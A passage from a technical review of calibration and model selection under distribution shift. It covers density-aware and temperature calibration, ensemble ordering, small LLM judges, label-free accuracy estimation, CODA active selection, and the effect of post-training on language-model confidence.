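Beemelmanns and colleagues tested the method on detectors that find cars, pedestrians and other objects for self-driving vehicles. For a camera-based detector on artificially damaged data, the average gap between confidence and the share of detections that were real was 13.0 percentage points without calibration. Isotonic regression, fitted separately for each type of object, reduced it to 7.4, and the density-aware version reduced it to 7.2. When they calibrated on scenes from Boston and tested on scenes from Singapore, the gap was 10.1 points without calibration, 5.1 with isotonic regression and 3.6 with the density-aware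 version.

For every calibrator tested, the density-aware version had the smaller classification error on both kinds of shift. But the gain was often small, and most of the improvement on damaged data came from fitting ordinary calibrators separately to each type of object. The paper's remark that ordinary calibration performed about as well as no calibration on damaged data holds only for the versions that treated all objects alike.

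### Eight image tasks with natural shifts

Roschewitz and colleagues compared many of these methods on 420 image classifiers and eight tasks. They trained some classifiers from scratch and fine-tuned others from foundation models, which are large networks already trained on very broad data. Most of the shifts were typical of deployment, such as mammograms from other scanners, tissue slides with different staining, and wildlife photographs from new places. One harsher task tested classifiers of real photographs on sketches and clip art.

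For single networks, adding unrelated images was the most reliable way to improve calibration under shift. It helped with every type of calibrator and on every task, although the images were always the same photographs of textures. Plain temperature scaling with these images did at least as well as energy-based scaling, a more complex method that uses the overall size of the logits to set a temperature for each input. Energy-based scaling normally uses unrelated images, unlike its competitors, so the images probably explain much of its advantage in earlier tests.

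Density-aware calibration helped considerably on mammograms, made some calibrators worse on tissue slides, and did little on several other tasks. The result for self-driving vehicles was more encouraging, but that study used a different version of the method, and its detectors had a representation for each object, not just for each image.

Better calibration on shifted data often meant worse calibration on source data. Roschewitz and colleagues saw this trade-off on five of the eight tasks. It was clearest with unrelated images, as expected if these mainly lower the model's confidence. After comparing several amounts on both source and shifted data, the team set the number of unrelated images at 10% of the calibration set's size. A developer without target data can't choose the number this way, and the best amount differed between tasks.

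Without post-hoc calibration, the best-calibrated networks under shift were those trained with both label smoothing and entropy regularisation, which penalises confident predictions. On two tasks, their ECE was half that of ordinary networks. After post-hoc calibration, no training loss was consistently better than the ordinary one, but fine-tuning from a foundation model helped regardless of the calibrator.

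In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a training method that needs no target data. They remove fine detail from some training images, so that the network relies more on shapes, and adjust the weight updates to protect calibration on source data. They report a 40% reduction in a binned calibration error on tissue slides. The method relies on the assumption that shifts mostly change fine detail, which seems plausible for staining or sensor noise but not for a change in what the labels mean.

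### Calibrating before or after ensembling

*Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (Rahaman and Thiery, 2021) advises averaging the ensemble members' predictions first and then fitting one temperature to the average. The averaged prediction's confidence, meaning its highest probability, can't exceed the members' average confidence. But averaging usually raises accuracy, so an ensemble of calibrated networks tends to be underconfident.

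On CIFAR-100, the individual networks were right 70.8% of the time and had an ECE of 2.1% after temperature scaling. The ensemble of these scaled networks was right 78.4% of the time, but its ECE was 13.2%. Averaging the unscaled networks and then fitting one temperature gave the same accuracy and an ECE of 3.4%.

Roschewitz and colleagues give the opposite advice for shifted data. In their ensembles of three networks, calibrating each member before averaging gave a consistently lower ECE on the shifted test sets. On source data, calibrating after averaging was better for five of the eight tasks, which mostly agrees with Rahaman and Thiery. The two papers give different advice because they focus on different data.

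Calibrating first is a poor choice on source data because it leaves the ensemble underconfident. That underconfidence is probably also why calibrating first works under shift, where it can offset a drop in accuracy, much as it did for the newer ImageNet networks. It would also explain another finding by Roschewitz and colleagues, that unrelated images often worsened the calibration of ensembles on shifted data. Averaging had already lowered the confidence, and the extra images lowered it further.

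This margin could easily be too large or too small. Rahaman and Thiery mostly used ensembles of 30 networks, and their one calibration test on damaged images supported their own advice. On CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise, fitting a temperature after averaging reduced the ensemble's ECE from 15.1% to 1.7%. They didn't test calibrating the members first in that experiment, but an ECE of 1.7% leaves little room for improvement, so calibrating after averaging can clearly work under shift too. A developer with labelled data that resemble the target can try both orders and compare their log loss.

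### Sixteen labels for a language-model judge

A few target labels may help more than any of these assumptions. Afrin and Shihab tested this with eight small judges (language models that grade another model's answers) of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. For answers to eight kinds of task, each judge gave a probability that the answer was correct. Combining each judge with every ordered pair of different tasks gives 448 transfers.

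For each transfer, the researchers fitted calibrators on 24 labelled answers from the source task and tested them on 24 from the target task. They also fitted calibrators on 16 other labelled answers from the target. The table shows the average Brier score on the target and the share of transfers in which calibration made that score worse.

| Calibrator | Average Brier score | Transfers made worse |
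|---|---|---|
| None | 0.414 | – |
| Platt scaling, source task | 0.362 | 34% |
| Weighted Platt scaling, source task | 0.362 | 34% |
| Platt scaling with EM correction | 0.437 | 49% |
| Temperature, source task | 0.267 | 13% |
| Temperature, all seven other tasks | 0.251 | 17% |
| Platt scaling, 16 target labels | 0.278 | 12% |
| Temperature, 16 target labels | 0.243 | 9% |

Afrin and Shihab emphasise the contrast between 34% for Platt scaling fitted on the source task and 9% for temperature scaling fitted on target labels, but the two differ in both data and calibrator. Using target labels reduced the share from 34% to 12% with Platt scaling, but only from 13% to 9% with temperature scaling, and the margins of error for the last two figures overlap heavily. Part of the problem is therefore Platt scaling. Its intercept reflects how often answers were right in the source task, which can be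 very different elsewhere, and about a fifth of the source fits were so flat that they gave nearly the same probability to every answer.

A judge that always outputs 0.5 has a Brier score of exactly 0.25, and the raw judges did much worse than that. Only the temperature fitted on target labels brought the Brier score below 0.25, and only slightly. A high temperature moves every predicted probability towards 0.5, so much of the apparent improvement may have come from removing bad information.

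Results from stronger judges show more clearly what target labels can achieve. For four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted on the source made 55% of transfers worse, partly because the raw scores were already better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started with a Brier score of 0.232. Source-fitted Platt scaling raised it to 0.284, while fitting on 16 target labels lowered it to 0.180 and made none of the 56 transfers worse. The Claude figures come from only one judge, so they are suggestive at best.

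A better Brier score didn't guarantee better decisions. Afrin and Shihab applied a rule that accepts an answer if its score is at least 0.5 and otherwise abstains, with a loss of 0.5. Platt scaling fitted on the other tasks raised the average loss from 0.507 to 0.728, because it pushed many scores below the threshold and cut the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37%. Abstaining every time would have given a loss of 0.5, lower than both averages. Temperature scaling couldn't have changed these decisions, because it never moves a score across 0.5.

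The size of that increase is hard to explain. Abstaining on 63% of answers adds a penalty of 0.315. If the penalty for a wrong acceptance is 1, the other 37% can add at most 0.37, for a total of 0.685. Either the penalty for a wrong acceptance is greater than 1 or one of the figures is wrong.

In theory, a calibrator can fail to transfer even when accuracy is the same on both tasks. Suppose a judge gives scores of 1/4 and 3/4 equally often, and these are calibrated on the source task. If the meanings of the two scores are reversed on the target task, accuracy is still 50%, but every score is off by 1/2. In the experiments, the difference in accuracy between tasks had a correlation of only 0.25 with the change in Brier score after Platt scaling, and 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers.

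They then built a statistical test that rejects a calibrator only if its error on the target must exceed a set limit. With 16 target labels, the test rejected no calibrators. In simulations with 1,024 labels, it rejected 13% of the calibrators that were off by more than ten points. The labels were much more useful for fitting a temperature.

Each task has only 40 questions, so one answer in a test set of 24 changes the measured accuracy by about four points, and the same questions recur in many of the 448 transfers. For two of the tasks, automatic text comparison and a small language model graded the answers, with no human check. Still, the researchers repeated the analysis with ten different random splits of the questions, and the temperature fitted on target labels made no more than 16% of transfers worse in any split.

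## How can a model be chosen for data unlike the validation data?

Models that score equally well on validation data can perform very differently on other kinds of data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of the image network ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points between copies. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. With that much spread, the best of 50 copies would typically score about 11 points higher than the worst.

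The validation scores were almost no help in predicting which copies these would be. None of the correlations between accuracy on ordinary and on damaged photographs was clearly different from zero, and the copies' small differences on ordinary photographs were about as large as chance would produce. A developer who kept the copy with the highest validation accuracy would in effect have picked one at random. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out source data but differ elsewhere. The problem persisted in a much larger pretrained network. Across thirty copies, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 points on photographs with altered contrast.

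Models with similar calibration on familiar data can also differ in calibration on new data. The team trained ten networks to detect an eye disease from photographs of the retina. Two of them had nearly identical calibration curves on the four types of camera used in training but clearly different ones on a fifth type, so no calibration set from the first four types could have shown which of the two to prefer.

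*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) found a related problem in research on training methods meant for new kinds of data. Which method seemed best could depend on the rule used to choose each method's final model. Most of the work since then has tried either to find a better rule than source accuracy or to show when source accuracy is good enough.

### When source accuracy is enough

Miller and colleagues found in 2021 that source accuracy often predicts target accuracy almost perfectly across a large collection of models. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, repeated the analysis on eight shifts, most of them with at least 150 networks. The relation is a straight line after a change of scale:

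Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b

Here Φ⁻¹, the probit function, turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution (0.5 becomes 0 and 0.975 becomes 1.96). This stretches the differences between accuracies near 100%. For CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set for CIFAR-10, the slope a was 0.842 and the intercept b was −0.216. A network with 90% accuracy on the old test set should get about 81% on the new one, and one with 95% should get about 88%. The line explained 99.9% of the variation between networks. When such a line exists and slopes upwards, the developer can choose a model by its source accuracy.

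The linear relationship between source and target accuracy doesn't always exist. A line explained only 26% of the variation on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from several hospitals, and 74% on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife camera photographs. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) cites other work in which source and target accuracy were unrelated or even negatively related, so choosing the best model on source data would tend to pick a bad one for the target data.

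The nearly perfect line also seems to conflict with the results for the 50 copies of ResNet-50, probably because the two comparisons cover different ranges of models. Miller's collection includes weak and strong networks of many designs, and its line shows that models that do much better on source data also do better on target data. The 50 copies perform almost equally well on source data, so their differences on target data are scatter around the line. That scatter is small compared with the whole range, but it may be all that matters to someone choosing among finalists.

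### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Developers often have plenty of unlabelled target inputs, and several methods estimate a model's accuracy from its confidence on these inputs. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that such methods, like recalibration, cannot work for every shift without an assumption about the shift.

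Average confidence is the simplest. The developer runs the model on the m target inputs and averages its confidences:

estimated accuracy = (1/m) Σⱼ conf(xⱼ)

This is right if the model's average confidence on target data equals its accuracy there.

Difference of confidences allows for a model that was already miscalibrated on source data. The developer measures how far average confidence falls between source and target, and subtracts this from source accuracy:

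estimated accuracy = source accuracy − (source confidence − target confidence)

It assumes that accuracy falls by exactly as much as confidence.

Average thresholded confidence, which Garg and colleagues introduced, counts confident answers instead of averaging them. The developer finds a threshold t such that the share of source inputs with confidence above t equals source accuracy. Then

estimated accuracy = share of target inputs with confidence above t

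Take ten source photographs and ten target photographs with these confidences:

| Data | Confidences, highest first |
|---|---|
| Source | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 |
| Target | 0.98, 0.96, 0.91, 0.88, 0.75, 0.72, 0.59, 0.58, 0.52, 0.45 |

Suppose the model is right on eight of the ten source photographs. The threshold must have eight source confidences above it, so it lies between 0.60 and 0.70, say at 0.65. Six of the ten target confidences are above 0.65, so the estimated accuracy is 60%. Average confidence would give 73%. Source confidence averages 82%, so the difference of confidences is about 8 points, and subtracting that from the source accuracy of 80% would give 72%.

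The method doesn't use which two source answers were wrong, so the threshold needn't separate right answers from wrong ones. A little algebra shows what it does need:

estimate − true accuracy = share of answers that are wrong and above t − share that are right and below t

On source data, the share of predictions made with high confidence equals the share that are correct, by construction. The estimate is correct on target data only if the two shares are still equal there, which requires as many high-confidence wrong predictions as low-confidence correct ones.

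Garg and colleagues tested the methods on many data sets after fitting a temperature on source data. The table gives the average absolute error in percentage points for one type of network, DenseNet-121. In these results, their thresholded method uses the entropy of all the class probabilities instead of confidence.

| Shift | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Thresholded |
|---|---|---|---|
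| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, artificial damage | 8.5 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-10, artificial damage | 11.9 | 11.1 | 3.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Living things, same subtypes | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |

Temperature scaling helped a lot even though it used no target data. On ImageNet's natural shifts, it cut the error of average confidence from 18.1 to 6.0 points. It also makes the first two methods give very similar results in most rows, because they are identical for a model whose source confidence equals its source accuracy.

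In the most worrying test, shown in the last row, all the methods were off by more than ten points. The classes stayed the same, but the target images showed subtypes that were missing from training, as if a dog classifier were tested on new breeds.

### When calibration drifts unevenly

The error of average confidence is the gap between confidence and accuracy on the target data. The error of the difference of confidences is the change in that gap from source to target. In the invented example from earlier, the network's accuracy fell from 86% to 66% and its confidence from 77% to 65%. Average confidence would estimate the target accuracy at 65%, which is nearly right only because two errors cancel, and the difference of confidences would estimate it at 74%.

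As with any selection criterion, an error that is the same for every candidate leaves the ranking intact. The ranking can go wrong when the error differs between candidates, as with these two invented networks:

| Candidate | Source accuracy and confidence (%) | Target confidence (%) | Target accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 75 |
| B | 90 | 85 | 70 |

Both estimators give 80% for A and 85% for B, so using either one would select B, the worse model. B's confidence fell less than A's, but neither estimator can distinguish a model that kept its accuracy from one whose confidence didn't respond to the change in the data.

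The satellite-image results described earlier suggest that this happens with real models. If nearly all of the encoders' ECE under the third level of cloud was overconfidence, average confidence would have overstated accuracy by about 40 points for the encoders trained on satellite images and 24 for those trained on ordinary photographs. An encoder trained on ordinary photographs would then have needed to be about 16 points more accurate than one trained on satellite images to match its average confidence.

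Thresholded confidence has the same weakness if some candidates make more confident mistakes than others. It is hard to tell from the experiments by Garg and colleagues how often this changes the ranking, because they kept one model fixed and varied the target data. Their results are good evidence that the method can detect a large drop in accuracy, but they don't test whether it can find the best of several candidates. Even an average error of two points is too large to separate candidates whose accuracies differ by one point.

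### Agreement between candidates

Baek and colleagues found a way to use many candidates together. They measured how often two networks give the same answer, which requires no labels, and compared this agreement on source and target data. Whenever the networks' accuracies lay on a line, the agreements of pairs lay on almost the same line. This suggests a procedure:

1. Measure each candidate's accuracy on labelled source data.
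2. For every pair of candidates, measure how often they agree on source data and how often they agree on target data.
3. Apply Φ⁻¹ to these agreements and fit a line, with slope a and intercept b.
4. If the pairs lie close to the line, estimate each candidate's target accuracy as Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b), where Φ reverses Φ⁻¹.

On CIFAR-10.1, the agreement line had a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. For a network with 95% source accuracy, it gives a predicted target accuracy of 88.6%, compared with 87.9% from the accuracy line, which requires target labels to fit.

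The method assumes that the two lines coincide. Baek and colleagues give no theoretical reason why they should, and found that they did so only for neural networks, not for other models such as random forests. The check in step 4 is the useful part, because it would have warned a developer that source accuracy was a poor guide on Camelyon17 and iWildCam, where a line explained only 23% and 42% of the variation in the agreements.

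This procedure can't improve on the ranking by source accuracy, however. It applies one rising line to all the candidates, so they come out in the order in which they went in. Baek and colleagues also give a refined version that can reorder them. For each pair i and j, let s be Φ⁻¹ of a candidate's source accuracy and z be Φ⁻¹ of its unknown target accuracy. Then

(zᵢ + zⱼ)/2 = Φ⁻¹(target agreement) + a · [(sᵢ + sⱼ)/2 − Φ⁻¹(source agreement)]

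With at least three candidates, the developer can solve these equations for all the z by least squares. A candidate that agrees with the others on target data more than the line predicts gets a higher estimate. That makes sense if the others are mostly right, but a candidate that shares their mistakes would also get a higher estimate.

The table compares the average absolute errors, again in percentage points.

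| Target data | Refined agreement | Thresholded confidence | Difference of confidences | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 3.87 | 4.51 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 2.06 | 1.14 | 11.50 | 66.2 |
| Satellite images | 1.30 | 1.53 | 2.60 | 2.89 |
| Camelyon17 | 5.47 | 11.93 | 13.57 | 13.30 |
| iWildCam | 4.95 | 12.12 | 5.02 | 4.46 |

(The 66.2 may be a misprint, because it is so far from the 6.0 that Garg and colleagues found on ImageNet's natural shifts.) Agreement did about as well as thresholded confidence where the linear trend held. Where the trend didn't hold, agreement was clearly better on Camelyon17, but average confidence was slightly better on iWildCam. Baek and colleagues nevertheless write that their method beat the others even in such cases.

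These are still errors in estimating accuracy. The paper also reports a rank correlation of 0.995 between the estimated and true accuracy of one network across many kinds of image damage. This shows that the method can identify which damage is worst for that network, but that doesn't help much in choosing between networks.

### Reweighting the validation examples

Importance-weighted validation goes back to the labelled source examples. The developer estimates the weights w(x) as in the previous section and uses them to average each candidate's loss ℓ on the n validation examples:

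estimated target loss = (1/n) Σᵢ w(xᵢ) ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The developer then picks the candidate with the lowest estimated error. Suppose again that two thirds of the source photographs are sharp and one third are blurred, and that the target has the opposite mix. Candidate A is right on 95% of sharp photographs and 65% of blurred ones, while candidate B is right on 90% and 72%. A is more accurate on the source data, at 85% to B's 84%. With weights of 1/2 for sharp photographs and 2 for blurred ones, the estimated accuracies are 75% for A and 78% for B, which match their true accuracies on the target.

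This method uses the labels of blurred photographs, so unlike the confidence methods, it can reveal that a candidate is confidently wrong on them. Like weighted calibration, it assumes covariate shift and enough overlap between source and target.

Deep embedded validation, which You and colleagues proposed in 2019, changes two things. It estimates the weights from the candidate's internal features, because comparing two collections of raw images is very hard. It also reduces the noise in the estimate:

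estimated target loss = mean(wℓ) − c · (mean(w) − 1), with c = Cov(wℓ, w) / Var(w)

The true weights average 1 over the source distribution. If the weights in a validation set average 1.2, heavily weighted examples are overrepresented and have probably distorted the average loss, so the formula corrects for this distortion. The method requires the probability of each label given the features to be the same in the source and target data. This may not hold even if the probability given the full input is the same, because features discard information.

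In *SIMSHIFT*, Setinek, Galletti and colleagues (2026) tested importance weighting and deep embedded validation as selection rules on networks that imitate slow engineering simulations, such as the rolling of hot steel. They trained the networks with methods that use unlabelled target inputs, and compared the two rules with plain source validation and with an ideal rule that used target labels. None of the three rules that work without target labels was consistently best. Across 13 combinations of task and network, the pairing of training method and selection rule with the lowest target error used plain source validation six times, importance weighting four times and deep embedded validation three times.

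The winning pairs came close to the ideal rule. On the steel task, for example, their lowest error was 0.199, against 0.195 for the ideal rule. But nobody could have identified those pairs without target labels, so these results are weak evidence of how well a developer would do in practice.

The benchmark is also a hard test for importance weighting. Setinek and colleagues gave the source and target separate ranges of the simulation's settings, such as the thickness of the steel. The same settings always produce the same result, so the relation between input and output doesn't change. But the two ranges don't overlap, so correct weights don't exist.

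### When labels are missing for a reason

Importance weighting takes for granted that the labelled source examples represent the source. In hospitals they often don't, because a doctor has to order a test before anyone knows its result. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, combine a correction for such selective labels with a correction for covariate shift. Their target loss is the average over all source patients of

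[pₜ(x) / pₛ(x)] · [D / π(x)] · ℓ

where D is 1 for patients with a label and 0 for the rest, and π(x) is the chance that a source patient with features x has one.

Suppose half the patients in the source hospital are old, and doctors test 80% of the young patients but only 20% of the old ones. In the target hospital, three quarters of patients are old. In both hospitals, a model is wrong on 10% of young patients and 30% of old ones, so its error in the target hospital will be 25%. Among 1,000 source patients, 400 young and 100 old ones have labels, and the model is wrong on 14% of these 500. Correcting only for age gives about 19%, and correcting only for the missing tests gives 20%. The share of young patients in the target hospital is 0.5 times that in the source hospital, and the share of old ones is 1.5 times. With both corrections, each labelled young patient therefore counts 0.5 / 0.8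 = 0.625 times and each labelled old one 1.5 / 0.2 = 7.5 times. The weighted error is then (40 × 0.625 + 30 × 7.5) / 1,000, which is 25%.

A weight of 7.5 makes the estimate noisy, so Ulichney and Coston also train a second model to predict the loss from a patient's features. They average its predictions over the target patients and use the weighted source labels only to correct its errors. The remaining bias depends on products of the errors in the predicted loss and in the weights, so it is small if both are fairly accurate.

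They tested this on records from intensive care units, with one hospital as the source and three others as shifted targets. With simulated outcomes, where they knew the true error, their estimator had the least bias in all three targets, but a method that corrected for only one of the problems had about the same total error in two of them. With real test results, the methods sometimes disagreed considerably, but the true error was unknown, so the disagreement shows only that the choice of method matters.

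The method makes demanding assumptions, including that a doctor's decision to order a test depends only on what the records contain. Every estimator became biased in simulations where an unrecorded factor affected both the decision and the outcome, and in simulations with conditional shift. Ulichney and Coston estimated the loss of one fixed model in their experiments. The formula works equally well for the difference in loss between two candidates, but they didn't test it as a way to choose between models.

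### Ranking chest X-ray models by pseudo-labels

A study from August 2026 does test a ranking directly. Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (2026), in *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*, asked which of six pretrained models would best detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from a Spanish collection, PadChest, using labels only from one of three American collections. They score each candidate in four steps:

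1. Sort the target images by the candidate's probability of pneumonia and divide them into bins of equal size.
2. Label all the images in a bin as healthy, add an equal number of source images with pneumonia, and train a simple classifier to separate the two groups. Measure its AUROC on held-out source images.
3. Label the same bin as pneumonia instead, add healthy source images, and repeat.
4. Take the difference between the two AUROCs, and combine the absolute differences from all the bins, starting with the bins at the extremes.

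If a bin really contains only healthy patients, the classifier in step 2 learns from correct labels and does well. The one in step 3 is trained to separate healthy patients from other healthy patients and learns nothing useful, so the difference is large. In a bin that mixes the two classes, neither labelling is much better than the other, and the difference is close to zero. A candidate with purer bins therefore gets a higher score. The method assumes that pneumonia looks similar enough in both collections for a classifier trained partly on one to work on the other.

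Larrea and colleagues compared the resulting ranking with the candidates' true AUROC on PadChest. When they trained a small classifier on top of each pretrained model, the ranking's Spearman correlation with true AUROC (1 for identical rankings) was 0.943 for all three sources. Ranking by AUROC on held-out source images instead gave 1.000, 0.829 and 0.943. When they did no training on source labels, ranking by source AUROC did better than their method for two of the three sources.

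These differences are tiny. With six candidates, swapping two adjacent candidates in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.943, and moving one candidate by two places lowers it to 0.829. Part of the ranking was also easy, because one of the six was a general-purpose model that came last every time.

The method's main advantage appeared when held-out labels were scarce. With only 100 held-out images from one source, its average correlation was 0.911, compared with 0.749 for source AUROC. But the researchers kept all of that source's nearly 4,000 training images, whose labels the method uses in steps 2 and 3. A hospital with only 100 labelled images in total would be in a much worse position. Before computing the scores, the researchers also adjusted the share of pneumonia cases in the target images to match the source. This adjustment requires target labels, although they say the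 method doesn't require the adjustment. The result is promising, but one disease and one target collection are too little evidence for a selection rule.

### Spending a few target labels well

If a developer can label some target examples, choosing them at random wastes many labels on examples that nearly all the candidates get right. Those labels do little to show which candidate is best. CODA, a method from Kay and colleagues, picks the examples one at a time.

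It starts without labels. CODA adds up all the candidates' probabilities for each example and treats the class with the highest total as a provisional label. It compares each candidate with these provisional labels to get a rough confusion matrix, and blends this with a cautious guess that the candidate is right half the time on every class. Each row of the matrix is a probability distribution over possible values, so it also records how uncertain the estimate is. The method then repeats three steps:

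1. Compute the probability that each candidate is the most accurate. For candidate k this is ∫ fₖ(a) Πⱼ≠ₖ Fⱼ(a) da, where fₖ(a) is the density of its possible accuracies and Fⱼ(a) is the chance that candidate j's accuracy is at most a.
2. For each unlabelled example x, work out how much its label would be expected to reduce the uncertainty about the winner, and ask a person to label the example with the largest reduction.
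3. Update every candidate's confusion matrix with the answer.

In step 2, uncertainty is the entropy H of the probabilities from step 1, and the expected reduction is

H(now) − Σ_c P(c | x) · H(if the label is c)

An example will usually score high if half the strong candidates predict "fox" and half predict "dog". Because the update applies to a whole class, one "fox" label also changes the method's estimate of how each candidate performs on other foxes.

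Kay and colleagues tested CODA on 26 image and text tasks, using over 3,500 trained models. They measured regret, the difference in accuracy between the best candidate and the one the method would choose at that point. CODA found a candidate within one point of the best with fewer than 25 labels in over half of the cases, and with fewer than 100 in over 80%. Kay and colleagues report that it needed over 70% fewer labels than the best earlier method. Over the first 100 labels, CODA had the lowest total regret on 18 tasks. On a task that moved from paintings to photographs, its total regret was 2.4 points, or 0.02 per step, compared with a total of 365 for random sampling.

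The results are less reassuring for the kind of shift that occurs in deployment. Kay and colleagues took four tasks from WILDS, a benchmark of shifts from real applications, choosing tasks where ordinary validation picked a model more than one point below the best. CODA did best on the satellite and wildlife images but did worse than random sampling on the tissue slides and toxic comments.

Part of the cause is uneven class sizes. The best model for toxic comments was right on 98% of the common class but only 54% of the rare one. CODA initially overestimated how common the rare class was, so it undervalued this model. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, it instead underestimated how common the rare class was and eventually chose a model that gave the same answer every time. Its total regret on CoLA was six times that of random sampling. A developer who knows roughly how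 common each class is in the target data could check for this problem before relying on CODA.

CODA's labels are also a poor basis for reporting the winner's accuracy or calibrating it. CODA selects examples on which the candidates disagree, so the winner will usually look less accurate on them than it is. A small random sample of target labels, kept out of the selection, avoids this bias and the optimistic bias of scoring a model on the labels used to choose it. The same sample can also be used to fit a temperature. In the experiments with language-model judges, 16 labels were already useful for this.

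## How well calibrated are language models after post-training, and what corrects them?

A language model that answers in free text has no fixed list of classes with a probability for each, so researchers have to choose how to measure its confidence. They mainly use three measures: the probabilities of the answer's tokens, the confidence the model states when asked, and the agreement between repeated answers. A model can be well calibrated on one measure and badly calibrated on another.

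### Three signals of confidence

On a multiple-choice question, the token probability is the softmax probability of the letter A, B, C or D. For longer answers, multiplying the token probabilities makes the answer look improbable, so researchers often take their geometric mean instead. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the product is 0.72 and the geometric mean is 0.85. Adding two entirely predictable tokens leaves the product at 0.72 but raises the geometric mean to 0.92, although the extra tokens are no evidence that the answer is right. In a variant called P(True), researchers show the model an answer, ask whether it is correct, and use the probability of "true" or "yes" as the confidence.

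Stated confidence is a percentage or a phrase such as "somewhat high" that the model writes on request. Reading it requires no access to the model's probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that users and other programs usually see only the text, so they rely on stated confidence and on behaviour such as hedging or refusing to answer.

A developer can measure agreement by asking the model the same question many times with random sampling and grouping the answers by meaning. If 35 of 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence in Paris is 0.70. This requires running the model 50 times instead of once.

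In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared several signals on MMLU questions. They tested base models, which have only learned to predict text, and the post-trained versions of the same models. The table gives the ECE for two of their six pairs.

| Signal | Llama 3.1 70B, base | Post-trained | Gemma 3 27B, base | Post-trained |
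|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the letter | 0.057 | 0.109 | 0.103 | 0.245 |
| P(True) | 0.027 | 0.113 | 0.043 | 0.318 |
| Stated percentage | 0.173 | 0.414 | 0.521 | 0.677 |
| Stated in words | 0.275 | 0.451 | 0.336 | 0.456 |

Post-training raised every figure, but the choice of signal often mattered just as much. Part of the difference arises because, for the last three signals, the researchers showed the model all four options one at a time and asked about each. Only a quarter of the options are right, so a model that approves of whatever it sees gets a very high ECE. If nearly all of Gemma's 0.677 is overconfidence, the model stated an average confidence of about 93% across right and wrong options.

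*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) reports calibration error for two confidence signals from GLM-4, a model with 9 billion parameters. On four classification tasks, the model's label probabilities had an ECE of only 0.016 to 0.086. On three tasks where it wrote an answer and then judged it with "yes" or "no", its ECE was 0.137 to 0.315. The tasks differed too, so the choice of signal may not explain the whole gap, but a developer who had checked only the label probabilities would have had no warning of the higher error. A calibrator fitted to one signal doesn't correct the others, so each signal needs its own test.

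### Why base models tend to be calibrated

Base models are trained only to predict the next token, so it isn't obvious why agreement between whole answers should be calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on log loss.

Suppose a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on a set of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering that answer's total probability across all phrasings from 0.7 to 0.6 would reduce the relevant part of the log loss from 0.696 to 0.673 per question. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that training probably makes such easy improvements. They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind can lower its loss.

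To make the adjustment, the model has to lower the probability of every opening that leads to "Paris", which is easy only if it can predict the distribution of its answers before its first word. It can plausibly do this for a trivia question but not for a maths problem that takes ten steps. The theory therefore predicts calibration for base models that answer directly, but not for models that reason first or were trained on something other than log loss. Only one of the argument's three steps has a full proof, so the case for it depends largely on the experiments.

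The experiments covered over 650 combinations of model, answering style and question set, with models of up to 72 billion parameters and 50 sampled answers per question. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and small ones did about as well as large ones. When they reasoned step by step about maths, they became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it might appear in only 30 of the 50 samples, which gives a confidence of 0.6 for an accuracy near 1.

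The researchers also trained a small add-on to predict a model's distribution of answers from the question alone. Models whose distributions were easier to predict were better calibrated. Developers can therefore partly check a model's calibration without having the correct answers.

### What post-training changes

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report provides the best-known early evidence that post-training harms calibration. The report found that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but became less so after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

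In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five base models and their post-trained versions 22,267 factual questions. They measured confidence in each answer as the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The last column of the table gives the share of answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 that were wrong. Each cell gives the base model's result first.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Wrong at 0.95 or above (%) |
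|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3 → 41.6 | 0.097 → 0.378 | 4 → 25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9 → 37.9 | 0.042 → 0.400 | 3 → 26 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.3 → 45.6 | 0.018 → 0.262 | 3 → 11 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7 → 47.6 | 0.017 → 0.264 | 3 → 11 |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0 → 43.4 | 0.066 → 0.371 | 4 → 23 |

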